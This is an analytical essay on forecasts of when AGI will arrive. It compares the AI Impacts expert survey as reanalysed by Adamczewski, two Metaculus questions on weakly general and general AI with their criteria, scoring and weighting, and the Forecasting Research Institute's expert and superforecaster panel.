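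He first replaced the gamma curves, after finding a pattern in the poor fits. The fitting procedure tends to match two points well and the third poorly, and the third is always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, reducing the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. This happens because the procedure gives a five-percentage-point error the same weight near 100% as near 50%, although near 100% it can change the odds enormously.

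Adamczewski's flexible curves pass exactly through every point, but they barely change the combined forecast because most of the gamma fits were already acceptable. It therefore matters little that the mathematics behind the flexible curves is proprietary, and he has published the fitted curves themselves.

He also took the median of respondents' probabilities for each year instead of the mean. He gives some evidence against the mean. In each section of the curve, the mean is close to the result of averaging the odds after raising every forecast below about 10% to that level and lowering every forecast above about 90% to that level. That discards a lot of information, which is odd when AI Impacts specifically asked respondents for their 10% and 90% dates.

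But the median has its own problem with the occupations answers. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. Suppose 51 people say 5% and 49 say 95%. The median is 5%. If two people switch from 5% to 95%, the median jumps to 95%, while the mean only rises from 49% to 51%. A median curve can therefore rise sharply over a few years even if hardly anyone's forecast crosses 50% in that time. This helps explain why his curve is so steep. It rises from 20% to 80% in 55 years, compared with nearly 800 years for all occupations under the old method.

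The last change was to pool the answers about tasks and occupations, which Adamczewski treats as two ways of asking about the same thing. Because fewer people answered about occupations, he resamples their answers until both questions count equally.

The 50% date moves because Adamczewski pools the questions. When he keeps them separate but still uses his own curves and medians, he gets median years very similar to AI Impacts'. A simple average of AI Impacts' two curves, with straight lines between the dates in the table, reaches 50% at about 2080, not far from his 2073. Using the median instead of a simple average mostly changes the two ends of the curve. The simple average reaches 20% in about 2037, compared with 2048 on Adamczewski's curve, and only 65% by 2110, when his curve has already passed 80%.

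His own ratings of the changes are unusually frank.

| Change | Effect | Confidence that it is an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible curves | Minimal effect on the numbers | High |
| Median in place of mean | High effect on the numbers | Very low |
| Pooling tasks and occupations | High effect on how people understand the result | Moderate |
| Showing the range of answers | High effect on how people understand the result | Very high |

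Of the changes that affect the numbers, the one he trusts most makes almost no difference. He chose the median mainly for convenience, because it gives the same curve whether one combines probabilities for each year or years for each probability.

One argument for pooling is that AI Impacts already merges the answers given in years with the answers given as probabilities, although those differ by a factor of two, and nobody reports them as separate forecasts. Adamczewski argues that anyone who objects to merging tasks and occupations should object to this too. The equal weighting is harder to defend. It would make sense if the two wordings measured researchers' beliefs equally well, but if one of them misled people, half of the pooled answer is an error. Until someone tests the explanations for the gap, 2073 is best read as a compromise between two questions and a poor guide to when either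 event will happen.

Adamczewski's main reason for pooling is that he thinks people will remember one number whatever AI Impacts does, and will pick the one they like if it publishes two. He checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results. Six gave only the date for all tasks, none gave only the date for all occupations, and one gave both.

Seven articles are a small sample, and their authors may have had innocent reasons. For example, more than twice as many researchers answered the tasks question. But AI Impacts also leads with the tasks date, 2059, in its summary of the 2022 results in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), and admits in brackets that it "biasedly" leaves out the occupations answers, which gave 2164.

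### How far apart the answers are

The shaded bands around the curves in AI Impacts' papers are 95% confidence intervals for the average. They show how much the average might change with a different sample of respondents, not the range of expert opinion. With enough respondents the band becomes very thin, even if no two of them agree. Grace and colleagues warn that the 2023 band is thinner than the 2022 one because the sample is larger, not because opinions have converged.

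Adamczewski shades the middle half of individual forecasts instead. A band holding 95% of them would have covered almost the whole chart. In 2103, when his combined curve reaches 80%, the middle half runs from 25% to 100%, which means that at least a quarter of respondents put the chance by then at practically 100%, while another quarter put it at 25% or less.

The raw answers are just as scattered. These are the ranges left after dropping the lowest and highest 15% of the 2023 replies.

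| | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until 50% likely | 7 to 50 | 20 to 200 |
| Chance within 20 years | 4% to 75% | 0% to 30% |
| Chance within 40 years | 10% to 95% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 0% to 60% |

Each column covers only one question and each row only one format, so differences between the questions or formats can't explain the spread of answers here. Researchers who read exactly the same words put the 50% date for all tasks anywhere from 2030 to 2073, even without the most extreme 30% of answers.

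Some of the spread in the pooled forecast, however, comes from how the questions were worded. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than divided. A researcher who would answer "20 years" to one question and "30% within 20 years" to another has no settled date in mind.

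## The Metaculus question on "weakly general AI"

Metaculus users draw their own probability curves, so analysts don't have to guess them from three answers. One of the site's best-known questions is when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system. In July 2026 the community's median date was August 2028. By late October the median had moved almost a year earlier, to 3 September 2027.

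The event is much narrower than either of those in the AI Impacts survey. A single system has to pass for a person in conversation, work out what pronouns refer to, do school mathematics and learn an Atari game from 1984, but it doesn't have to be able to do a human job.

### From 1,800 forecasts to one date

Metaculus users don't bet money or need expertise. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* compares them to Wikipedia editors, who often work for the pleasure of contributing. About 1,800 people had forecast on this question by October 2026. Metaculus leaves bots out of its community forecasts by default, although bots are now among the best forecasters on the site. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026.

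Users answer a date question by placing a bell-shaped curve on a time axis. One slider sets the most likely date and others set the curve's shape. Users can combine up to five curves and weight them, so someone who thinks the event will come either next year or in several decades can draw two humps. The axis for this question runs from March 2020 to January 2200, and users can also put probability beyond its end. In August 2025 the community gave 2.3% to dates after 2200, which has to include any chance that the event never happens.

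Metaculus then keeps only the latest forecast from each user and numbers these from the oldest (1) to the newest (N). The nth forecast gets a weight of

w(n) ∝ e^√n

The weighted curves add up to one community curve, and the headline date is its median. With these weights, it takes about √N new or revised forecasts to change the result substantially, where N is the number of forecasters. For 1,800 forecasters, that is about 42.

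The weights favor recent forecasts more heavily than they appear to. With 1,800 forecasts, the newest 57 carry half of the total weight, and the 900th has about 1/250,000 the weight of the newest. The headline date therefore mostly reflects the views of the few dozen people who forecast last. This lets the date respond quickly to news, but the people who revise an AGI forecast in a given week may be the ones most impressed by that week's news.

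Without the weights, very old forecasts would distort the date. Metaculus normally withdraws a forecast after 10% of a question's lifetime unless the user reaffirms it. This question's lifetime is 180 years, so a forecast from January 2020 can remain active until 2038.

### What a good forecast earns

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) has a closing date of 1 January 2200. Anthony is presumably Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who co-founded Metaculus. The distant date lets forecasters predict a long wait, but it also removes nearly all the reward for a good forecast.

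Metaculus bases all of its scores on the logarithm of the probability a user gave to what happened. For a date question, the logarithm is ln f(T), where T is the date of the event and f(T) is the height of the user's curve at that date. The site's *Scores FAQ* describes two versions. The Baseline score compares a forecast with a flat curve across the whole range. The flat curve scores zero, and the best possible score on a date question is 183. The Peer score compares a forecast with everyone else's, so the scores on each question add up to zero. Like the Brier score, both reward users for forecasting what they believe.

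Metaculus averages each user's score over the question's whole scheduled life. If the event comes early, every remaining day counts as zero. Otherwise, users could exploit questions that can only end early in one way, for example by giving a Moon landing before 2030 nearly 100% at first and lowering the number later. If a user scores s on every day from joining at time a until the event at time T, their final score here is

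s × (T − a) / 180

with times in years. Someone who entered the best possible forecast in late October 2026 would earn about 0.9 points if the event came on 3 September 2027. The same forecast, held since the opening day, would earn about 8. The median Baseline score on questions about dates and quantities is 14.

Metaculus also calculates a "spot" score from the forecasts standing at one chosen time. For this question, that time was 20 January 2020, two days after the question opened, so nobody who joined later can receive a spot score.

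An honest forecast still earns more than a dishonest one, but the difference is tiny, and the same hour of work earns far more on a question that ends next month. Human entrants in the September Metaculus Cup shared $5,000 for forecasts on questions that had ended by then. On the AGI question, the main remaining incentive is to be right in public, since Metaculus calls it one of its most-cited questions. This may motivate people to follow AI news, but it is less likely to make them read the question's rules about an Atari game.

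Some users don't take the question very seriously. In October 2025 the page listed "key factors" that users had voted on. The two with the most votes were a Chinese war against Taiwan, which supposedly made an early date more likely, and an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna. A suggestion about AI agents reliably completing chains of more than 50 steps had one vote.

### Four tests for one system

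The question opened in January 2020 as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The title later changed to "weakly general AI", but Our World in Data's republished copy, *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), lists the same four tests. A harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened in August 2020.

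The system must reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. The Loebner Prize was an annual chatbot contest, and its silver medal was for a program that judges could not tell from a person in a text conversation. Nobody ever won the silver medal, and the contest has not taken place since 2019, but any university lab can run a similar test. GPT-4.5 passed one in March 2025, but a strict judge might not call that reliable, because the conversations lasted five minutes and the researchers told the model to play a character. Still, a leading model could probably pass if its developer let it pretend to be a person.

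The system must also score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense. For example, in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. Anthony suggests WinoGrande, a public collection of such problems. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on it in 2023, just below the required score. Models from 2026 very probably reach 90%, and anyone with access to one could check in an afternoon. Companies have little reason to publish the result, because the test is too easy to show a difference between their new models and older ones.

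The system must match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam, using only images of the exam pages. In 2016 that took a score of 600 out of 800. OpenAI reported 700 for GPT-4 in 2023, though it supplied the questions largely as text. The system must also have been trained on fewer than ten SAT exams, which is harder to satisfy. Developers train large models on much of the web, where SAT papers are easy to find, so most leading models have probably been trained on more than ten. Only a developer can search its training data to check, and no company is likely to train a leading model without SAT papers just to settle a forecasting question. Read literally, this condition could rule out every leading model, however good it is at mathematics.

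The Atari game is *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player looks for keys and avoids traps in a maze. It was notoriously hard for programs that learn from points, because a player must make many correct moves in a row before scoring any. The system must learn the game using the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play (21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second). Before 2020, researchers at Uber had built a program that mastered the game, but it needed far more play and could do nothing else.

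A developer or university lab could connect a general model to an Atari emulator, count the playing time and publish the result, but no such run has settled the question. On the play-money betting site Manifold, one person gave the Atari game and the requirement for a unified system as reasons for betting against *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*

That requirement means one system must pass all four tests and be integrated enough to explain its answer to an SAT problem or report on its progress during the game. It excludes a chatbot joined to a separate game-playing program. It is less clear whether a model would qualify if it wrote and trained such a program by itself, which the coding agents of 2026 could plausibly do. A sceptic could object that the model had built a player, as a software engineer might, but had not learned the game.

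The question would resolve after either a public demonstration or a confident and credible statement by a developer that an existing system can pass. A developer such as OpenAI or Google could make that statement in a press release. In a dispute, Anthony and two AI experts of his choice would decide by majority vote.

But a company would gain little from such a statement, which would have to vouch for its training data and announce that its model can reliably fool people into thinking it is human. In return, the company would be recognised only for building "weakly general" AI. Metaculus recognises a similar problem in its yes-or-no questions, where a high burden of proof, or the need for a lot of research, favours "No". On a question about dates, the same burden favours a late answer.

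### How the date has moved

Archived copies of the question page show how the median has changed. An archive may store an old version of a page, so the figures can be older than the archive date. Ordering the copies by number of forecasters is more reliable, because that number normally only grows.

| Date of the figures | Forecasters | Median date | Wait until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before December 2024 | 1,516 | 12 November 2027 | unknown |
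| Before December 2024 | 1,523 | 21 October 2027 | unknown |
| December 2024 | not given | December 2026 | 24 months |
| July 2025 | 1,663 | 2 May 2027 | 22 months |
| August 2025 | 1,674 | 19 April 2027 | 20 months |
| October 2025 | about 1,700 | 17 October 2027 | 24 months |
| June 2026 | about 1,700 | 23 June 2028 | 24 months |
| July 2026 | about 1,800 | 23 August 2028 | 25 months |
| October 2026 | about 1,800 | 3 September 2027 | 10 months |

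The forecaster counts matter most for the top two rows. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* had 1,516 forecasters when its figures were recorded, so the figures must be at least a year older than their November 2025 storage date.

The median date had also shifted before this. It was 2028 in October 2022 and later 18 October 2025, the date Manifold's bettors saw. That day passed without a result. From December 2024 to July 2026, the median moved more steadily. It slipped by about twenty months over those nineteen months, so the forecast date remained about as far away as before, even though AI systems became much more capable over the same period.

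### Why the date stayed two years away

A forecaster can push the date back every year without becoming more pessimistic. Suppose the event has the same chance of happening at every moment, at a rate of h per year. Let S(t) be the probability that it still hasn't happened after t years. Then

dS/dt = −hS, so S(t) = e^(−ht)

The median wait m is the time at which S has fallen to one half:

e^(−hm) = 1/2, so m = ln 2 / h ≈ 0.69 / h

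If nothing has happened after s years, the probability of waiting at least t more is e^(−h(s+t)) / e^(−hs) = e^(−ht), the same as it was at the start. The median remaining wait therefore stays the same, and the median date moves a year later with each year that passes without the event.

A two-year wait implies that h is about 0.35, or a 29% chance in any one year. At that rate, there is a 58% chance that nothing happens for nineteen months. The lack of a result between December 2024 and July 2026 was therefore very weak evidence that the forecasters were wrong.

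The community's curve is somewhat more spread out than a constant rate would produce. With a median wait of two years, a constant rate would put the first quarter of the probability within ten months and the last quarter beyond four years. On the Metaculus curve in June 2026, the first quarter ended on 11 November 2026, less than five months away, and the last quarter began in March 2032, more than five and a half years away. The spread is probably wider because the curve combines forecasts from people who thought an announcement was close and people who thought it would take many years.

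With a curve like this, the median should move later by more than a month for each month without a result, because forecasts of early dates fail first. The figures from August 2025 allow a rough test. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) then had 25% of the probability before 9 January 2026, 50% before 19 April 2027 and 75% before 5 June 2030. Straight lines between these points put about 34% before 20 June 2026. If the question were still unresolved on that date, the new median would be the point on the old curve that splits the remaining 66% in half, which falls in the first half of 2029.

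The actual median in June 2026 was about a year earlier, in June 2028. So the forecasters had become somewhat more optimistic since August, even though their date had moved fourteen months later. This assumes they agreed that no system had yet qualified. The forecasters with the most weight in June may also have differed from those in August.

Still, this change is small given how much AI improved over the period. If the tests were still too hard for AI, each better model should have made a pass more likely and shortened the wait. A nearly flat rate is easier to explain if the models can already do most of what the tests require and the delay comes from people. Suppose a capable system exists, and r is the yearly rate at which somebody runs all four tests properly and persuades Metaculus that the system passed. Then h equals r, and a smarter model doesn't change it.

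On this account, the date slips because the chance stays constant, and the chance stays constant because too few people are willing to run the tests. Other forecasts on the site fit this account. By October 2026 the community expected the best score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, to reach 96.5% before 2027. Forecasters who expected that probably did not think high-school mathematics was holding AI back.

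Metaculus also asks how many months will separate weakly general AI from the first superintelligent AI. The median answer was 42 months when Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* had 1,523 forecasters, 33 months in October 2025 and 28 months a year later. Adding these gaps to the dates for weakly general AI puts superintelligence in about April 2031, July 2030 and January 2030. These dates are rough, because medians don't strictly add and only about 350 people answered the superintelligence question. But they suggest that users expected faster progress in AI even while the date for weakly general AI hardly changed. A shrinking gap is also what we would expect if paperwork is delaying the official arrival of weakly general AI.

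The question's rule for choosing the date counts against this explanation. It uses the date when someone first publicly describes the successful system and its capabilities, even if the tests or the ruling come later. If a lab showed in 2029 that a model from 2026 could pass every test, the answer might be 2026. But testers will probably choose the newest model, and a 2026 press release that didn't mention *Montezuma's Revenge* might not count as describing the relevant capabilities. So slow testing probably does push the answer later, though by less than if the question asked for the date of the ruling.

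The same rule helps explain the latest figures. In the copy from 26 October 2026, the community puts a quarter of its probability on dates before 23 September 2026, a month before the copy was made. Unless the figures are older than the copy, some forecasters think that a qualifying system is already public and only the proof is missing. Leaving out the probability on dates before the copy, roughly 27% of the total, moves the median from September 2027 to the second half of 2028, again about two years away.

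The fall in the headline date may therefore partly reflect a growing belief that the event has already happened. That can't be the whole cause, because the forecast's 75th percentile also moved, from March 2032 in June to November 2029 in October. The median for the harder AGI question moved more than two years earlier over the same months, so forecasters apparently changed their minds about AI generally. The weak-AGI question also drew 65 new comments between June and October, compared with 52 in the nearly eight months before. Yet because of the weights, a few dozen people could have caused most of the change in the date, and a few dozen others could move it back to 2028.

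## The Metaculus question on "general AI"

In July 2026, Metaculus users forecast that the first "general AI system" would arrive in October 2032, and weakly general AI in August 2028. The general AI question opened on 23 August 2020, seven months after the one on weakly general AI. It replaces the Atari game with a robotics test, and its other tests are longer or more difficult.

### The four tests

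As in the weaker question, a single, integrated system has to pass everything. The Metaculus text requires it to:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the participants can send text, images and audio files, and the judges ask hard questions that favour the humans and try to unmask the machine;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, on its own, using suitable robotic hardware and instructions that a person could read;
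- average at least 90% across the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that includes law, medicine and mathematics;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, with the first program it writes for each.

One successful demonstration is enough for the Turing test and for the car. Metaculus staff judge whether the Turing test was well designed, but the question's text sets no pass mark. A later Metaculus question about long Turing tests does set one, requiring at least half the judges to rate the AI as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants.

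The question's MMLU requirement used to be stricter. *Forecasting AGI*, a blog post from early 2025 that compares forecasts from several sites, quotes a version that also required 75% in every subject. The copy of the question page in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, saved in March 2026, omits this requirement. A nearly perfect system could have failed the old version because a few MMLU subjects, especially virology, have many questions with wrong answer keys.

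The question can be resolved in much the same ways as the weaker one. As written, it allows the question's author and two AI experts to rule that a system meets the criteria even if nobody has tested whether it can assemble a model Ferrari.

### What is left to pass in 2026

Leading models can almost certainly pass the MMLU test. *Forecasting AGI* gives a score of 88.7% for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. In August 2025, the Metaculus question *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020) was still open, with a median of 18 August 2025 and a quarter of the probability on dates before 29 October 2024. Some of its 85 forecasters presumably thought a model had already reached the required score but nobody had made it official.

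The programming test is probably within reach too, but there is less evidence. A Metaculus question covers only the introductory problems in APPS, which are one level easier than the ones that count here. It lists best scores of 7.08% for 2022 and 54.5% for 2023, and users expected about 84% for 2025. *Forecasting AGI* found only a 22% result for GPT-4 and guessed that o3, a later OpenAI model, would exceed 50%. It based this guess on a second coding test, SWE-bench Verified, on which GPT-4 also scored about 22% and o3 scored 71.7%.

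Coding models in 2026 are much better than o3, so the remaining difficulty may lie in APPS itself. A program counts as correct only if it passes every check for its problem. If more than one problem in ten has a faulty check that rejects correct programs, even a perfect programmer can't reach 90%.

Passing for a person during two hours of hostile questioning is much harder than doing so in five-minute conversations, as GPT-4.5 did. A judge has time to return to an earlier answer, send a photograph, or ask about something that only a machine would know. A judge can also identify most commercial chatbots by asking how to make a chemical weapon, because they refuse politely in a familiar corporate style. Passing therefore depends partly on whether a developer wants to build a system that convincingly poses as human.

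The model car is probably the biggest obstacle. *Forecasting AGI* thought so in early 2025, provided that APPS did not contain too many errors. The question links to assembly guides from De Agostini, a publisher that sells detailed kits. A robot has to find each small part, hold it the right way round and fasten it without breaking anything, and a mistake early on may only show when a later part doesn't fit. A language model can read the instructions easily, but that is the smaller half of the job. (The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a news article from spring 2023, makes the test sound harder still by leaving out that the car is a scale model.)

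Comparisons with other forecasts give only mixed support for the idea that the robot requirement makes the date late. In July 2026, the harder question's median date was about four years later than the weaker question's, down from nearly six years in October 2025. In early 2025, Manifold's users gave a 47% chance that an AI able to do any intellectual task would arrive before 2028, with no robot required, while the median for the Metaculus question was mid-2030.

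But a different group of forecasters gave later dates in October 2022. Hadshar, in an account written with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament on a question with almost the same tests, but with an easier one, *Montezuma's Revenge*, in place of the robot. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. On the day the tournament ended, Metaculus users gave 2040 for the version with the robot. So the choice of forecasters made a difference of up to twenty years, even though the later dates were for the easier tests.

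### Whether a pass would mean that AI can do all human work

Forecasters have argued for years about whether meeting this question's criteria would count as AGI. Those who find the criteria too easy point out that most of the tests are short. An exam question takes a person a few minutes and an interview problem perhaps an hour, while an accountant or an engineer must keep track of a project for months. *Forecasting AGI* similarly says that the models of early 2025 could answer graduate-level science questions (o3 scored 87.7% on one such test) but could not work independently enough to replace remote workers.

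Traders on the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* give a 76% chance of yes. The market's creator will decide after the Metaculus question resolves, based mainly on whether the system that meets its criteria has some fundamental limit that would prevent it from running a company or developing a new medicine. The 76% is very weak evidence because the market has only seven traders, who have staked very little play money.

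The question's text only rules out a bundle of specialised programs, so a developer could still train one system on exam questions, programming puzzles and thousands of hours of scale-model assembly. That system might pass every test without being able to do much else. The usual defence is that the tests are too different from one another for this to happen, but language models did well on exams in dozens of subjects long before they could do the jobs those exams are for.

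Other forecasters think the question's criteria are too demanding. An AI that could do all office work but couldn't control a robot hand would transform the economy but wouldn't meet them. The MMLU requirement is also beyond any individual, because nobody knows subjects as varied as law, virology and abstract algebra well enough to average 90% across all 57.

Both complaints are correct, which makes the question a poor measure of when AI can do all human work. A system could pass without being able to nurse a patient or manage a building site, and the question has no cost requirement. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the event in the AI Impacts survey, is much more demanding. Machines that can do every task can also build a model car and pass an exam, so AI must be able to pass these tests by the time HLMI arrives. Someone could therefore consistently accept both the Metaculus date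 of 2032 and the survey date of 2042.

It is also unclear how many users are forecasting the tests in the question. Some suspect that many enter a date for their own idea of AGI instead. The forecasts from August 2025 give some reason to think so. Users put a quarter of the probability on dates before 28 November 2027, little more than two years away, even though the event includes a robot assembling a complicated kit. Users who hadn't read the question closely could have produced this forecast, but so could users who were optimistic about robots or expected a lenient ruling.

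### How the date has moved

| Date of the figures | Forecasters | First quarter of the probability ends | Median | Last quarter begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | not given | not given | mid-2057 | not given |
| 31 October 2022 | not given | not given | 2040 | not given |
| Spring 2023 | not given | not given | October 2031 | not given |
| Before February 2025 | 1,421 | June 2027 | November 2031 | April 2042 |
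| February 2025 | 1,499 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
| August 2025 | 1,741 | November 2027 | July 2032 | December 2041 |
| 30 October 2025 | about 1,800 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |
| March 2026 | about 1,800 | not given | September 2032 | not given |
| July 2026 | about 1,900 | not given | October 2032 | not given |

The first and third rows come from The Decoder and the second from Hadshar. The rows with quartiles come from archived copies of the Metaculus question (with 1,421, 1,499 and 1,741 forecasters), except the October 2025 row, which comes from the page for Anthony's weaker question. That page also showed the harder question's forecast. The March 2026 figure comes from Longterm Wiki.

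The table doesn't include the latest change. Between June and late October 2026, the median moved more than two years earlier, which would put it at around 2030.

The forecasts from before 2022 are less certain. People discussing "the" Metaculus AGI date in spring 2022 said that it had been 2032 in 2020, had climbed to 2047 by October 2021, and had just dropped from 2042 to 2036. These figures probably belong to the weaker question. The Decoder gives October 2042 as that question's date in about spring 2022, and mid-2057 as the harder question's. Hadshar quotes a tournament team writing in 2022 that the AGI date had fallen 15 years in recent months, to 2042, which also implies an earlier date of 2057. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) mentions a range of 2035 to 2040 for February 2021 but doesn't specify the question. The harder question's date may therefore never have climbed from 2032 to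 2047.

The largest fall in the median forecast between two reliably dated values came in the winter of 2022–23. The median was 2040 on 31 October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later and GPT-4 the following March, and soon afterwards the median had fallen to October 2031. The Decoder thinks progress in language models was probably the reason. This is a guess, but a plausible one, because nothing else that winter seems important enough to have moved the date by nine years.

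Later swings are harder to explain. The median reached its earliest date, April 2030, about two months after OpenAI announced o3, which may be a coincidence. By August 2025, the median was more than two years later. The edit to the MMLU test can't be the reason, whenever Metaculus made it, because it made the question easier, which should have made the median earlier.

New forecasters could have caused this move without anyone changing their mind. The number of forecasters rose by 242 between February and August 2025. Metaculus gives recent forecasts much more weight, so if all the newcomers had forecast after everyone else, they would have held about 95% of the total weight. The real share must be lower, because existing users also revise their forecasts. The same problem arose in spring 2022, when one of the two AGI questions went from 284 forecasters to 354 in a month. Those 70 newcomers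 could have held up to 87% of the weight under today's formula. Metaculus could settle this by publishing the median among people who forecast both before and after a swing.

The page's list of "key factors" is unhelpful because its labels appear to be swapped. The March 2026 copy lists AI companies losing their funding and a war over Taiwan as factors that would make AGI come earlier, and proof of reliable AI agents as one that would make it come later.

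### When movement is a warning sign

Good forecasters change their minds when they learn something, so a median that goes from 2030 to 2033 and back within two years is not necessarily unreliable. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin show how much movement to expect from a rational forecaster.

Let p₀ be the forecaster's probability today and p₁ the probability tomorrow, after some news. A rational forecaster can't expect the news to raise the probability on average, because then they should raise it today. The expected value of p₁ is therefore p₀, and it follows that

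E[(p₁ − p₀)²] = E[p₁²] − p₀²

Now measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain. The expected fall in uncertainty is

p₀(1 − p₀) − E[p₁(1 − p₁)] = E[p₁²] − p₀²

The two right-hand sides are equal. Adding up the steps shows that, in general, the expected sum of squared changes equals the expected fall in p(1 − p). Someone whose forecasts move much more than this, on average, is reacting to noise.

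A perfectly rational forecaster can easily go from 0.6 to 0.4 and then to 0.7, even though the movement, 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13, is larger than the fall in uncertainty, 0.24 − 0.21 = 0.03. Suppose two pieces of news are due, and each can turn out either way with equal chance. The first moves the forecast from 0.6 to 0.4 or 0.8. The second moves it from 0.4 to 0.1 or 0.7, or from 0.8 to 0.6 or 1. At every step, the average of the two possible forecasts equals the current one.

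| Path | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 0.6, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Average | 0.105 | 0.105 |

The suspicious path occurs one time in four. The rule holds only on average, so testing a forecaster takes many questions, not just the one about the arrival of general AI.

The test also needs the probability of a fixed event, which a median date doesn't provide. Linear interpolation between the quartiles gives a rough estimate. The chance of general AI before July 2032 was about 51% in the oldest copy that gives quartiles, 57% in February 2025, 50% in August and 45% at the end of October. The movement is about 0.011 and the fall in uncertainty about 0.002.

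There was more movement than the rule predicts, but both numbers are tiny, and four snapshots miss any movement in between. The calculation is more useful for showing how much the shift in the median overstates the change in opinion. The median moved from April 2030 to June 2033, while the chance of AGI before July 2032 fell by only 12 percentage points.

The fall from 2057 to 2031 was a much bigger change. Nobody seems to have published the quartiles for spring 2022, but suppose users gave general AI a 15% chance of arriving before November 2031, then 50% a year later. A rational forecaster who starts at 15% has at most a 30% chance of ever reaching 50%, since reaching it more often would push the average forecast above 15%. Such a rise would be somewhat unusual but far from impossible.

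Forecasters can also move too slowly. In November 2026 several well-known forecasters brought their dates forward after a report from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complained that they should have done much of this months earlier, because the AI companies had already described how fast their work was going. If he is right, their revisions were predictable, and a rational forecaster's revisions never are. Slow updating lowers the movement total. A single jump from 20% to 60% adds 0.16, while four steps of ten points add 0.04. A community could therefore pass the test even if its newcomers overreact and its long-standing members update too slowly.

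## The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and combine forecasts, puts its questions to the same people every month. This mostly avoids a problem with Metaculus, where it is hard to tell whether a date moved because people changed their minds or because different people answered. In the spring of 2026, the median expert on the Institute's panel expected AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both groups answered on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100. Without that assumption, the experts' date is seven or eight years later.

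### Who sits on the panel

The institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. Each month, members answer five or six questions and explain their reasoning. Every question comes with background data and written rules for deciding the outcome.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that the institute looked for experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so its search went well beyond the researchers with conference papers whom AI Impacts surveys. By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one survey.

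| Experts | Number | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 are professors, and ten are among the 200 most cited authors in AI |
| AI industry employees | 76 | 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economists | 68 | 54 are professors |
| AI policy experts | 119 | Most work at think tanks and similar organisations, such as Brookings and RAND |

Of the roughly 4,000 people on the institute's lists, 280 (7%) took part, compared with a 10% response rate in the latest AI Impacts survey. Most of the other experts presumably came through recommendations, which the institute also accepted.

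Those who joined differed from those invited in two ways that could affect the dates. Only 8% worked at a leading AI company, compared with 18% of invitees. Some 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about advanced AI is common, compared with 14% of invitees. The institute weights the answers so that the panel resembles the original list in age, experience, employer and several other respects. The weighting barely changed the main results of the first three surveys, so these imbalances probably don't matter much. As with the AI Impacts survey, though, weighting can't show whether the company researchers who joined think differently from those who declined.

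The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. They therefore have a proven record on elections and wars, but not necessarily on AI.

The institute asks all three groups the same questions and compares their median answers. Experts receive about $167 per survey and typically spend 44 minutes on it, while superforecasters receive half as much and typically spend 90 minutes. The institute also pays prizes for accuracy, whereas AI Impacts pays respondents the same amount regardless of accuracy. But no panelist will win an accuracy prize soon for a forecast about 2050, so the prizes mainly encourage care on the short-range questions.

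### What the panel means by AGI

The eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It asked how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists, and in what year this will happen if it does. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

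- In every primarily non-physical occupation, in all sectors, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (judged by 2025 performance) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The word "every" makes this very demanding. An AI that beat nine out of ten accountants, lawyers and programmers at nearly all their work would still not count if it was a mediocre air traffic controller. A system that a company kept for its own use wouldn't count either. But the system doesn't need a robot body, and it can cost considerably more than the people it outperforms.

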